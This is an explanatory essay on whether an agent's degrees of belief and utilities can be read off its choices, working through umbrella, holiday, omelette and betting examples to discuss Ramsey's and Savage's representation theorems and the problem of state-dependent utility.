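# Can an Agent's Beliefs and Preferences Be Read Off Its Behaviour?

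## What would it mean to read beliefs and preferences off behaviour?

People explain one another's actions by pairing a belief with a desire. When Ana leaves home with an umbrella, her neighbour concludes that she thinks it may rain and wants to stay dry. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, makes such explanations exact by assigning numbers to how strongly Ana believes it will rain and how much she values staying dry or having her hands free. It then uses these numbers to calculate what she should do. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that the numbers can also be calculated from what someone would choose. Some later philosophers went further and held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being an agent whom a procedure of this sort interprets correctly. Many economists make the more modest claim that the numbers summarise choices and need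 not correspond to anything in the agent's mind.

The neighbour's guess is reasonable, but other explanations also fit Ana's action. She may expect a dry day and be returning the umbrella to a friend. She may expect strong sun and want the shade. Or she may be almost certain of mild, dry weather and not mind carrying an umbrella. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) describes the same difficulty with animals. An observer must already know what an animal thinks to tell from its behaviour what it wants, and vice versa.

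### Putting numbers on Ana

An agent's *degree of belief* in a proposition is how strongly she believes it, usually a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Much of the literature says "credence" instead. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that stands for how much the agent values it. This has nothing special to do with money or selfishness. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utilities take in everything that motivates the agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles. A *preference* is an agent's ranking of one thing over another. It is a mental state and not the same as a choice, although some economists use the word for the choice itself. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the agent's degree of belief that it will result. If option A leads to outcomes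 O₁ to Oₙ in circumstances S₁ to Sₙ, then

EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ),

where P gives degrees of belief and U gives utilities. Standard decision theory tells a rational agent to pick an option for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the umbrella case with these figures:

| | It rains (degree of belief 0.6) | It does not rain (0.4) |
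|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (5) |
| Leave it at home | wet (0) | dry with free hands (10) |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so Ana should take it. (The word "expected" misleads a little here. If she leaves the umbrella she will get 0 or 10, and never 4.)

Suppose her degrees of belief stay the same, but the utilities change to 4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry with free hands. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now comes to 4 and leaving it to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. What she should do therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are as well as on their order. The step from encumbered to free was as large as the step from wet to encumbered under the first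 set of utilities, and is now twice as large.

Only ratios of this kind, between differences in utility, are meaningful. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the advice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature scales. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing, but if one temperature difference is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

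The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so we can assign 0 to being wet and 1 to being dry with free hands. Let *u* be the utility of being dry but encumbered, and *p* Ana's degree of belief in rain. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of *u*, and leaving it has 1 − *p*. If she strictly favours the option with the higher expected utility, she takes the umbrella when *p* + *u* is greater than 1. Even if the neighbour assumes that Ana maximises expected utility and cares only about these three outcomes, he or she learns only this inequality from watching her. The table's figures (*p* = 0.6, *u* = 0.5) satisfy it. So do *p* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.95, which describe someone who thinks rain unlikely and barely minds the weight, and *p* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.1, which describe someone who is nearly sure of rain and hates carrying things.

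More choices narrow the range. Suppose Ana thinks a coin is fair, and is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and letting the coin decide whether she stays dry with free hands or gets wet. Then *u* must be 0.5, and her taking the umbrella now shows that her degree of belief in rain is above 0.5. A *representation theorem* establishes how far this method can go in general. It proves that, if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, one can describe them as maximising expected utility for some degrees of belief and utilities. One typical condition is transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, state the typical result in a strong form, on which the preferences fit exactly one set of degrees of belief and, apart from the choice of zero and unit,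 one set of utilities. Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic theorems that start from preferences alone.

### From a moving arm to a degree of belief

The theorems start from preferences, which nobody can see. The neighbour sees only Ana's bodily movements, and needs three inferences to get from those to her beliefs. Any one of the three can be wrong even if the other two are right.

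*From bodily behaviour to choices.* Ana's fingers close round a handle and her arm rises. This counts as choosing an umbrella over no umbrella only if she takes the thing to be an umbrella. If she mistook it for a walking stick in the dark hallway, she made a different choice with the same movement. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the economists' practice of treating preference as choice, but concedes that the description of the options has to fit what the agent believes or perceives about them. Otherwise a person who merely learns something new will look inconsistent. Describing the options therefore requires some assumptions about the agent's beliefs before any can be inferred from her choices. Economists can accept this, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that it is a much bigger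 problem for anyone who hopes to begin with physical facts alone, because a preference for tea over coffee is already a mental state *about* something, and an interpreter who knows only physics is not entitled to assume it.

*From choices to preferences.* People act out of habit, on impulse, or against their better judgement. Ana may pick up the umbrella every morning without ranking anything, or leave it behind out of laziness while thinking she ought to take it. "Preference" here means a mental ranking, so a choice is evidence of a preference, but it can be poor evidence. The two could not differ if "preference" just meant what someone would choose.

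The theorems apply to the step from preferences to degrees of belief and utilities, provided that the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, which real people's may not. Even then, they show only that one *can describe* the agent as having certain degrees of belief and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg note that one can also describe a bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that description is false even though it fits what the machine does.

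### Measuring, constituting and "as if"

There are at least three views on what makes an agent that fits a description count as having a belief, and writers who cite the same theorem often have different views in mind.

On one view, degrees of belief are real states of an agent that help to cause her preferences, so a theorist can use the preferences to measure the beliefs, much as people read temperature from the height of a column of mercury. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold a view of this kind, which they call mentalism. They observe that archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Economists might likewise use only choices as evidence and still have theories about minds. Dietrich and List see no good reason to limit the evidence to choices, and would also accept what people say about themselves and, where it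 helps, findings about the brain.

A bolder view is that beliefs *consist in* facts about preferences, or in wider facts about how an agent behaves and is disposed to behave. This is the core of *interpretationism*, which holds that having certain beliefs and desires is being correctly interpretable as having them. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, though their views differ a good deal. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, reads Davidson and Dennett as holding that there is no truth about what someone believes beyond what an ideal interpreter would conclude. He does not count Lewis as an interpretationist, because Lewis had no special interest in interpreters. Lewis asked how the other facts about a person *determine* the facts about what they believe, whether or not anyone could find them out.

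The third view is that talk of belief and utility is a useful "*as if*" description of choice. The theorist claims only that agents who choose consistently behave as if they were maximising expected utility. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made a well-known case for this view, called "mindless economics", in 2008. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that two economic theories that predict the same choices have the same content, whatever mental terms each uses. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, finds that philosophers typically take degrees of belief and utilities to be psychologically real, while economists typically take them to be mere representations of preferences.

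That division is a bit rough. According to Schwarz, economists commonly assume that the utility function that fits an agent's choices is the agent's *true* utility function. That is a claim about what utility is, so it belongs with the second view, not with "as if".

A story from Meacham and Weisberg shows how these views differ. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him all the degrees of belief and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain course of action would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her endangered, but he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Anyone who applies the theorem to his preferences will get his old beliefs and values instead of his current ones. Someone who thinks of preferences as a measuring instrument can accept this as a strange but possible case of a false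 reading. Someone who thinks that beliefs consist in facts about preferences has to reply that the story makes no sense, because Holmes's beliefs could not change while his preferences stayed the same. On the "as if" view, the old numbers are not mistaken as long as they still predict what Holmes does.

The story does not refute the second view, because it persuades only readers who already accept that an agent's beliefs can differ from what its preferences suggest. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and argue that the theorem does not rule out such cases, so ruling them out requires a further premise about what belief is.

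Dietrich and List argue that economists should provisionally accept that beliefs and preferences exist as mental states. The best theories of economic decisions include something that plays the part of beliefs and something that plays the part of preferences. In any normal science, which they take economics to be, researchers provisionally accept that what their best theories postulate exists, as physicists did with the Higgs boson before anyone had detected it. This is a decent reply to anyone who distrusts mental states merely because they are unobservable. It is weaker against Thoma, who favours the behavioural reading for a different reason. People and animals arrive at their choices in many ways, by deliberation, habit or impulse, and researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't specify mental causes can cover all of these, and Thoma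 thinks it a mistake to give that up. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing what people do, but that the behaviouristic one is indispensable for saying what they ought to do.

### Two distinctions about what is left over

Someone can hold that beliefs consist in facts about behaviour without denying that there are beliefs. A *reduction* explains what something is in other terms and keeps it. The temperature of a gas, for example, is a matter of the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but gases still have temperatures. An *elimination* drops the notion. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield, whom Dietrich and List quote, expected science to discard words such as "mind" and "ideas" and to treat speech as noises with no ideas behind them. Lewis wanted a reduction. Gul and Pesendorfer want a limited elimination, which removes mental states from the science of economics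 but not from everyday talk. Interpretationism need not be reductive. Byrne points out that an account of belief in terms of what an ideal interpreter would *judge* still mentions a belief, the interpreter's own.

The other distinction is between *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible interpretations equally well, and *indeterminacy*, the stronger claim that there is no fact about which of them is right. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the stronger claim about the meanings of words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that he held that there is no determinate meaning to discover, rather than that meanings are hard to discover.

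Dietrich and List illustrate the weaker claim with a dinner guest from the work of the economist Amartya Sen. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is missing, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples produces both choices, because the guest first picks medium over small and then small over medium. The guest avoids the largest apple on offer out of politeness. But an observer can't tell from the choices alone whether the guest has elaborate preferences about apples-in-a-situation, follows a rule of manners, or wants the host's good opinion. Dietrich and List think that one of these explanations may well be correct and the others wrong, and that an observer could make progress by asking the guest or watching other dinners. By contrast, it seems indeterminate whether Ana values a dry walk with free hands exactly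 twice as much as one with the umbrella, since the zero point is a convention, and hardly anyone objects to that indeterminacy.

The hard case is when two incompatible interpretations fit equally well with everything an agent does and would do. Someone who uses behaviour only to measure belief can say that one interpretation is true but behaviour cannot show which. An interpretationist who allows no other facts to count must either find a further constraint on correct interpretation or accept that the agent's beliefs are to that extent indeterminate. Davidson and Dennett both accept some indeterminacy. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what an agent believes, so they take a surviving rival interpretation as evidence that the reduction has failed.

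## How can degrees of belief be calculated from preferences?

Ana's choice about her umbrella depended on two things her neighbour didn't know: her degree of belief in rain and how much she minds carrying things. A bet for money seems to remove the second unknown. If Ana values every pound equally, the price she will pay for a bet on rain depends only on how strongly she believes it will rain.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to define degrees of belief. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) states his definition in terms of a bet's price and its stake, which is the sum the bettor receives if the proposition is true. A bet is fair for a person if she is willing to take either side of it. Her degree of belief in the proposition is the price of a fair bet on it divided by the stake, provided that this ratio is the same for every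 bet on the proposition that she finds fair. For example, if Ana would either buy or sell, for 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, her degree of belief in rain is 0.6. De Finetti wavered over whether this ratio *is* the degree of belief or only measures it.

### Bets can change beliefs

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, described betting as the old-established way of measuring belief. He thought it "fundamentally sound" but too narrow and too inexact. An extra pound is worth less to someone who has many, so the price Ana will pay for a bet depends on the sums involved as well as on her beliefs. She may also enjoy or dislike the excitement of gambling. Very small stakes reduce the first problem, but people don't bother much about trivial sums. And offering a bet may change the opinion that the experimenter wants to measure, much as putting a charge into an electric field can disturb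 the field.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson think this last difficulty, which they call the interference problem, goes deeper than the others. You may be fairly confident of falling asleep tonight, but a bet on it could keep you awake, so you would refuse a bet at odds that match your actual degree of belief. Similarly, a bookmaker might require you to agree to take either side of a bet before telling you which side you have. The offer doesn't change your degree of belief, but you sensibly decline because you suspect that the bookmaker knows more than you do.

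Bets on an agent's own actions are even less reliable for measuring her degrees of belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that the agent considers only how much she would gain from such a bet. Suppose Ana would pay £5 to avoid singing at a party. She refuses a bet that costs £1 and pays £2 if she sings, because she would gain only £1, but accepts one that costs £100 and pays £200, because she would gain £100. The ratio of price to payout is one half in both bets, so no single ratio can be her degree of belief that she will sing.

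According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, a bet reveals roughly how strongly the agent believes that the proposition *would* be true if she made the bet, supposing that she had the chance to make it. This equals her present degree of belief only if neither the bet nor the chance to bet makes a difference. An experimenter measuring beliefs can try to avoid cases where they do, but a philosopher who defines degrees of belief as betting rates can't, because people do have beliefs about such things as whether they will sleep tonight.

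Ramsey responded by keeping the bets but removing the money. "All our lives we are in a sense betting", he wrote, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. He imagines himself at a crossroads, fairly sure which road is right, when he sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the shorter the detour he will make. If arriving at the right place rather than the wrong one is worth 10 units to him, and the inconvenience of the longest detour he would make is 2 units, his degree of belief that he is on the right road is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. This calculation doesn't involve money, but it needs numbers for how much he minds the walk and how much he wants to arrive. Ramsey had to find such numbers without first knowing the agent's degrees of belief.

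### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey used gambles of the form "A if *p* is true, B if it is false", where *p* is a proposition and A and B are outcomes. His outcomes are ways the whole world might go, but for a simpler example, suppose Ana prefers a week's holiday in Lisbon to a week at home.

Ramsey first needs a proposition that Ana believes to degree one half, and he can't ask her for the number. He looks for one whose truth makes no difference to her in itself, which he calls *ethically neutral* (morality has nothing to do with it). The usual example is that a coin will land heads. Ana compares "Lisbon if heads, home if tails" with "home if heads, Lisbon if tails". If she thought heads more likely she would prefer the first gamble, and if she thought tails more likely she would prefer the second. Suppose she is indifferent. Writing L and H for the utilities of Lisbon and home, and P for her degree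 of belief in heads, her indifference means that

L × P + H × (1 − P) = H × P + L × (1 − P),

which simplifies to (L − H) × (2P − 1) = 0. She is not indifferent between Lisbon and home, so L − H is not zero, and P must be one half.

Ramsey can now use the coin to compare differences in utility. Suppose Ana is indifferent between "W if heads, Z if tails" and "X if heads, Y if tails". Both sides of the coin have the same weight for her, so U(W) + U(Z) = U(X) + U(Y). Rearranging gives U(W) − U(X) = U(Y) − U(Z), which means that W is better than X by as much as Y is better than Z. If X and Y are the same outcome, that outcome lies halfway between W and Z.

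*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) shows how to build a utility scale by repeatedly finding midpoints. Suppose Lisbon has a utility of 10 for Ana and home has a utility of 0. She finds a week at the coast exactly as good as "Lisbon if heads, home if tails", so the coast gets 5. She finds a week in the mountains exactly as good as "Lisbon if heads, the coast if tails", so the mountains get 7.5. Further midpoints fill in the gaps. The scale can also be extended beyond its ends. For example, if Lisbon is halfway between home and some better outcome, that outcome gets 20.

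With this scale the neighbour can measure how strongly Ana believes any proposition, neutral or not. He or she looks for an outcome D that Ana finds exactly as good as the gamble "A if *p*, B if not". If she maximises expected utility, then U(D) = P(*p*) × U(A) + (1 − P(*p*)) × U(B), and rearranging this gives

P(*p*) = (U(D) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(B)).

Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for Lisbon, 7.5 for a week in the mountains and 0 for home. If she finds the week in the mountains exactly as good as "Lisbon if it rains tomorrow, home if not", her degree of belief that it will rain tomorrow is (7.5 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.75. The choice of zero and unit for the utility scale doesn't affect the result, because the formula is a ratio of differences in utility.

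Ana may care about the rain for its own sake. Ramsey therefore adds in a footnote that A must include the truth of *p*, and B its falsity. So the 10 must be the utility of Lisbon with a wet day tomorrow, and the 0 must be the utility of home with a dry day tomorrow.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Ramsey proves that degrees of belief measured in this way obey the laws of probability. The simplest law, that the degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1, follows directly from the formula. Exchanging A and B gives Ana a degree of belief in a dry day of (7.5 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 0.25. Ramsey adds that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke the laws. Someone who believed both in rain and in no rain to degree 0.6 would pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains and 60p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1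 whatever the weather.

This is a weaker proof that beliefs obey the laws of probability than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that his definition already presupposes that the two degrees of belief add up to 1. The 1 − P in the equations above uses this assumption. He also has to assume that the ratio will be the same whichever suitable outcomes the experimenter uses. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, show by elementary algebra that the second assumption is equivalent to saying that a single number for *p* fits all of the agent's gambles on it. They see no motive for this assumption except convenience.

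Bradley answers that Ramsey was trying to measure beliefs, not to justify a theory of them, and every measurement relies on some theory of the thing measured. Ramsey acknowledges that his theory, which says that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want, is false in general, but he compares it with Newtonian mechanics, which is also false and still useful. Bradley's answer seems right, and the assumption that Gaifman and Liu complain of can also serve as a check. If Ana's preferences about holidays give 0.75 for her degree of belief in rain and her preferences about concert tickets give 0.5, then she is not maximising expected utility and the neighbour should trust neither number.

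Other requirements are harder to meet. Ana must be able to compare every outcome with every other outcome and with every gamble. Between any two outcomes there must be a third that is midway in value, which requires infinitely many outcomes. For every gamble, there must also be an outcome that is exactly as good. An experimenter with a limited list of holidays will usually get a range for Ana's degree of belief rather than an exact number.

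Ramsey's experimenter must also make his offers credible, so Ramsey imagines persuading the subject that he has "the power of the Almighty". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who came to believe this would change many other beliefs too, so Ramsey's method suffers from the same interference that he found in money bets. Bradley suggests asking people what they would prefer *if* such gambles were reliable. They then needn't believe anything odd, but they do have to reflect on their own preferences and report them. Bradley accepts this requirement, though it is a considerable drawback for anyone who hoped to get beliefs from behaviour alone. He notes that an experimenter who only records choices could study earthworms as well as philosophers, whereas his version of Ramsey's method is closely tied to language and self-consciousness.

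### What does the number stand for?

Before giving his method, Ramsey says that the degree of a belief is a *causal property* of it, roughly how far the person is prepared to act on it. He rejects the idea that it is the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. A belief that Ana never acts on still has a degree if she would act on it in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it.

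Bertrand Russell objected that beliefs cannot differ from other ideas only in their effects, since identical causes would have identical effects. Ramsey agrees, but doesn't think he needs to know how the causes differ. Physicists could tell a larger electric current from a smaller one by how far each deflected a magnetic needle, long before they knew what a current was.

This sounds like the view that beliefs are real states which preferences help to measure. But Ramsey also writes that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until one specifies how to measure it, which sounds more like defining belief by the procedure. Bradley denies that Ramsey was an operationalist, someone who thinks that a quantity is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, thinks that Ramsey had operationalist sympathies, but also finds in him an early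 version of functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do.

Ramsey, who founded the method, changed his mind within three years about what it finds. *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short manuscript from 1929, replaced the psychological reading of his theory. He now took probability to express a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. This moved him towards the view that the numbers describe a pattern in what an agent does, and away from the view that they measure some quantity in her head.

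### Is the coin really neutral?

Ramsey's scale requires at least one ethically neutral proposition. He explained the idea using Ludwig Wittgenstein's early theory that the world consists of independent elementary facts. Two possible worlds could then differ in only one fact, and a proposition about that fact would be ethically neutral if Ana never cared which of two such worlds was actual. Few philosophers now accept Wittgenstein's early theory.

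Bradley gives a definition that does without it: *p* is ethically neutral if adding *p*, or its negation, to any other proposition never makes that proposition better or worse. Elliott's counterexample is the proposition that *either* the coin lands heads and Ana gets $100,000, *or* it doesn't and someone kicks her in the shins. Adding "heads" makes this proposition better, because Ana then gets the money, and adding "not heads" makes it worse, so "heads" is not neutral. The same construction works for any proposition that could be either true or false, even one about a dust storm on Mars, so on this definition no such proposition is even roughly neutral.

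One could require *p* to be neutral only with respect to the outcomes that appear in the gambles. Elliott's trick proposition is then no longer a problem, because it isn't one of the prizes. That is probably enough for an experimenter with a coin and a list of holidays. Bradley also thinks that some propositions are close enough to neutral for a theory this idealised. Elliott replies that nothing guarantees that a given person has any neutral propositions among her outcomes. If "degree of belief" just means what Ramsey's method would find, a person without neutral propositions would have no degrees of belief at all, which is absurd.

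Elliott therefore proves a new theorem that doesn't need neutral propositions. Ramsey swaps the *same* two outcomes between heads and tails. Elliott swaps outcomes that are *equally good*. Suppose Ana cares whether her team wins tonight. She finds "the team wins and I get £100" exactly as good as "the team loses and I get £150", and she finds "the team wins and I get nothing" exactly as good as "the team loses and I get £50". Now offer her two gambles:

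- £100 if the team wins, £50 if it loses
- nothing if the team wins, £150 if it loses.

The first gamble gives her the better level of satisfaction if the team wins and the worse level if it loses. The second swaps the two levels. If she is indifferent between the gambles, she must believe to degree one half that the team will win. Her feelings about the team do not distort this result, because she already took them into account when judging which outcomes are equally good.

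We can then compare differences in utility in much the same way, and the rest of Ramsey's construction goes through. However, this requires many equally good outcomes. For any two outcomes, Elliott needs a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half, an outcome as good as the first in which the proposition is true, and an outcome as good as the second in which it is false. He calls this a reasonably strong assumption, but it is easier to believe than the assumption that Ana doesn't care about the coin under any circumstances. The construction still requires complete rankings.

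### Savage's bets on events

Ramsey works out utilities first and uses them to calculate degrees of belief. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) starts with how the agent ranks events by probability, turns this ranking into numerical degrees of belief, and only then assigns utilities.

In his theory, a *state* is a way the world might be, a *consequence* is something that might happen to the agent, and an *act* is any rule that assigns a consequence to every state. In his best-known example, a man whom Gaifman and Liu call John has to finish an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell.

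| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |

Savage lays down seven postulates about the agent's preferences between acts. An *event* in these postulates is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. In plain words:

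1. The agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
2. If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, only what they lead to within that event matters for her choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
3. If she prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it given any event that she doesn't regard as practically impossible.
4. Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on what the prize is.
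5. She is not indifferent between all consequences.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into a finite number of events so improbable that changing what either act leads to in any one of them would not alter her preference.
7. If an act is at least as good as each of the consequences that another act might have, it is at least as good as that other act. (This extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.)

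Bradley finds these more persuasive as rules of rationality than Ramsey's axioms. The sure-thing principle, for instance, has some appeal to people who have never heard of utilities, whereas there is little reason to accept some of Ramsey's axioms unless one already accepts expected utility theory.

By definition, rain is more probable for Ana than a late train if she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if the train is late. The prize can be anything Ana would rather have than not. The experimenter doesn't need odds or sums of money, so it doesn't matter that a second pound is worth less to Ana than the first.

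To get numbers from an ordering, imagine a wheel with eight slices that Ana thinks equally probable, in the sense that she doesn't mind which slice carries the prize. She would rather bet on rain than on any five slices, but would rather bet on any six than on rain. Her degree of belief in rain then lies between 5/8 (0.625) and 6/8 (0.75). If each slice is cut in half, and she also prefers betting on rain to betting on any eleven of the sixteen, the range shrinks to between 0.6875 and 0.75. With 1,024 slices it would be less than 0.001 wide, and as the slices get ever thinner it narrows to a single number.

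Savage uses his sixth postulate instead of a wheel. It guarantees that the agent can always divide the world more finely. He proves that she can then divide it into any number of *nearly* equal parts, where "nearly" means that any group of parts is at least as probable as any group with one part fewer. Some such postulate is necessary. Gaifman and Liu cite a 1959 counterexample with only five states, in which an ordering of events meets all of de Finetti's conditions for "more probable" but no assignment of probabilities agrees with it. The postulate also implies that there are infinitely many events. In the omelette example, which has two states, John's preferences limit his degrees of belief and utilities but don't fix them.

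According to Savage's theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy the postulates, there is exactly one probability function over events, and one utility function over consequences apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, though Savage does not require this for infinite series of events. The probability function is unique only among descriptions that give each consequence the same utility in every state, so the theorem doesn't rule out other probabilities combined with utilities that vary from state to state.

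### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's agent must rank a great many acts. Any assignment of a consequence to each state counts as an act, so the omelette example, with six consequences and two states, has 36 acts. John can perform three of them. With ten states and only three consequences, there would be 59,049 acts.

Some of these acts are impossible. Savage's proof requires that for every consequence there is a *constant act*, which has that consequence in every state. One constant act produces a good six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu grant that John can imagine such an act, but they think it is too much to ask even an idealised agent to take it seriously enough to rank it against throwing the egg away. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same objection to an act by which a coin toss would control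 whether there is a nuclear attack. The problem is worse for someone who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour, since no one can observe John choosing an act that he cannot perform.

Savage also uses constant acts to rank consequences independently of the states in which they occur. Bradley remarks that hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot afternoon. If we split it into two consequences, "hot chocolate in the cold" and "hot chocolate in the heat", the constant act for the first would have to deliver hot chocolate in the cold even on a hot afternoon. Ramsey avoids this problem because his outcomes already include the relevant facts about the world.

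Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. Savage's method of finding probabilities needs no others, because every bet on an event has two results, the prize or no prize. One can assign these two consequences utilities of 1 and 0, then find the utility of any other consequence by looking only at states in which it can happen.

Suppose John's degree of belief that the sixth egg is good is 0.8, and he can choose between two acts. The first gives him the six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no prize if it is rotten, so nobody has to imagine making the omelette with a rotten egg. The second gives him the prize if the egg is good *and* a wheel stops on certain slices, and no prize otherwise. If he is indifferent between the acts when the probability that both conditions are met is 0.6, then 0.8 × U(omelette) = 0.6 × 1, and the omelette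 has a utility of 0.75.

The result covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Savage considered limiting his theory to such acts, since even the length of a human life in microseconds has only finitely many possible values. He decided against it because the same reasoning would rule out infinite sets throughout applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his theory is meant as a philosophical account of subjective probability, and that people only have to choose between finitely many options. They also prove that Savage needed only countably many events (as many as there are whole numbers), far fewer than he assumed.

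Their repair still relies on a large assumption, that the prize is worth the same to Ana whether or not it rains. Suppose it is worth more to her on a wet day than on a dry one. She may then prefer to bet on rain even if she thinks a dry day more likely, and an observer who applies the definition of "more probable" to her choice will wrongly conclude that she thinks rain more likely.

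## Do preferences fix a single set of beliefs and values?

Ana's preferences fit many different combinations of beliefs and values, even if they satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Knowing all of her preferences, including how she ranks acts that nobody could perform, would therefore not let her neighbour tell whether she expects rain or especially likes winning prizes on wet days.

### The same ranking from different beliefs

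Suppose Ana's degree of belief in rain is 0.5, and her utilities are 4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry with free hands. We can describe her differently by raising her degree of belief in rain to 0.8, multiplying the utility of every outcome in the rain by 0.625, and multiplying the utility of every outcome on a dry day by 2.5.

| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry | Expected utility |
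|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella (beliefs 0.5 and 0.5) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it at home (beliefs 0.5 and 0.5) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Take the umbrella (beliefs 0.8 and 0.2) | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Leave it at home (beliefs 0.8 and 0.2) | 1.25 | 20 | 5 |

The expected utilities stay the same because each change in belief cancels a change in utility (0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5). This holds for every act, so the two descriptions rank all acts the same way. In the first description, Ana has no idea whether it will rain, while in the second she is fairly sure it will but cares four times as much about what happens to her on dry days as on wet ones.

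The second description uses *state-dependent* utilities, meaning that an outcome's utility depends on the state in which it occurs. In general, if P(s) is Ana's degree of belief in a state s, we can replace it with any other degree of belief Q(s) and multiply all utilities in that state by P(s)/Q(s). Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that if an agent regards every state as possible, her preferences fit any nonzero degrees of belief that add up to 1.

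Savage's postulates do not prevent this, though they seem designed to. They require Ana to rank consequences in the same order whatever the weather, and to prefer betting on the same event whatever the prize. Both requirements concern her preferences, which are the same under both descriptions. They exclude utilities whose order changes when it rains, but not utilities that are only scaled up or down. Ana can compare an outcome in the rain with an outcome on a dry day only by comparing acts, and in an act the utility of each outcome is multiplied by a degree of belief. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls Savage's restriction to utilities that are constant across states a "convention" that the axioms do not imply.

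Baccelli argues that Ramsey's coin doesn't help either. Ana is indifferent between "Lisbon if heads, home if tails" and the reverse. Her indifference fits a degree of belief of one half in heads, with a utility of 10 for Lisbon and 0 for home. It also fits a degree of belief of one third, if Lisbon has a utility of 15 when the coin lands heads and 7.5 when it lands tails, since 1/3 × 15 and 2/3 × 7.5 are both 5. An experimenter can reasonably assume that Ana doesn't value Lisbon twice as much because of a coin toss, since hardly anyone does, but her preferences among gambles do not support this assumption about her values over the alternative.

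### Mr Smith's bets

Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) illustrates the problem with a less fanciful case. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, makes Mr Smith a surgeon whose wife wants his honest opinion of her chances before she decides whether to have the operation. She asks a decision theorist to elicit his opinion by offering him bets.

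Suppose Mr Smith believes to degree 0.5 that his wife will survive her operation, and that any sum of money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He will then be indifferent between receiving £100 if she lives and receiving £200 if she dies. A theorist who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will wrongly conclude that he believes to degree 2/3 that she will survive.

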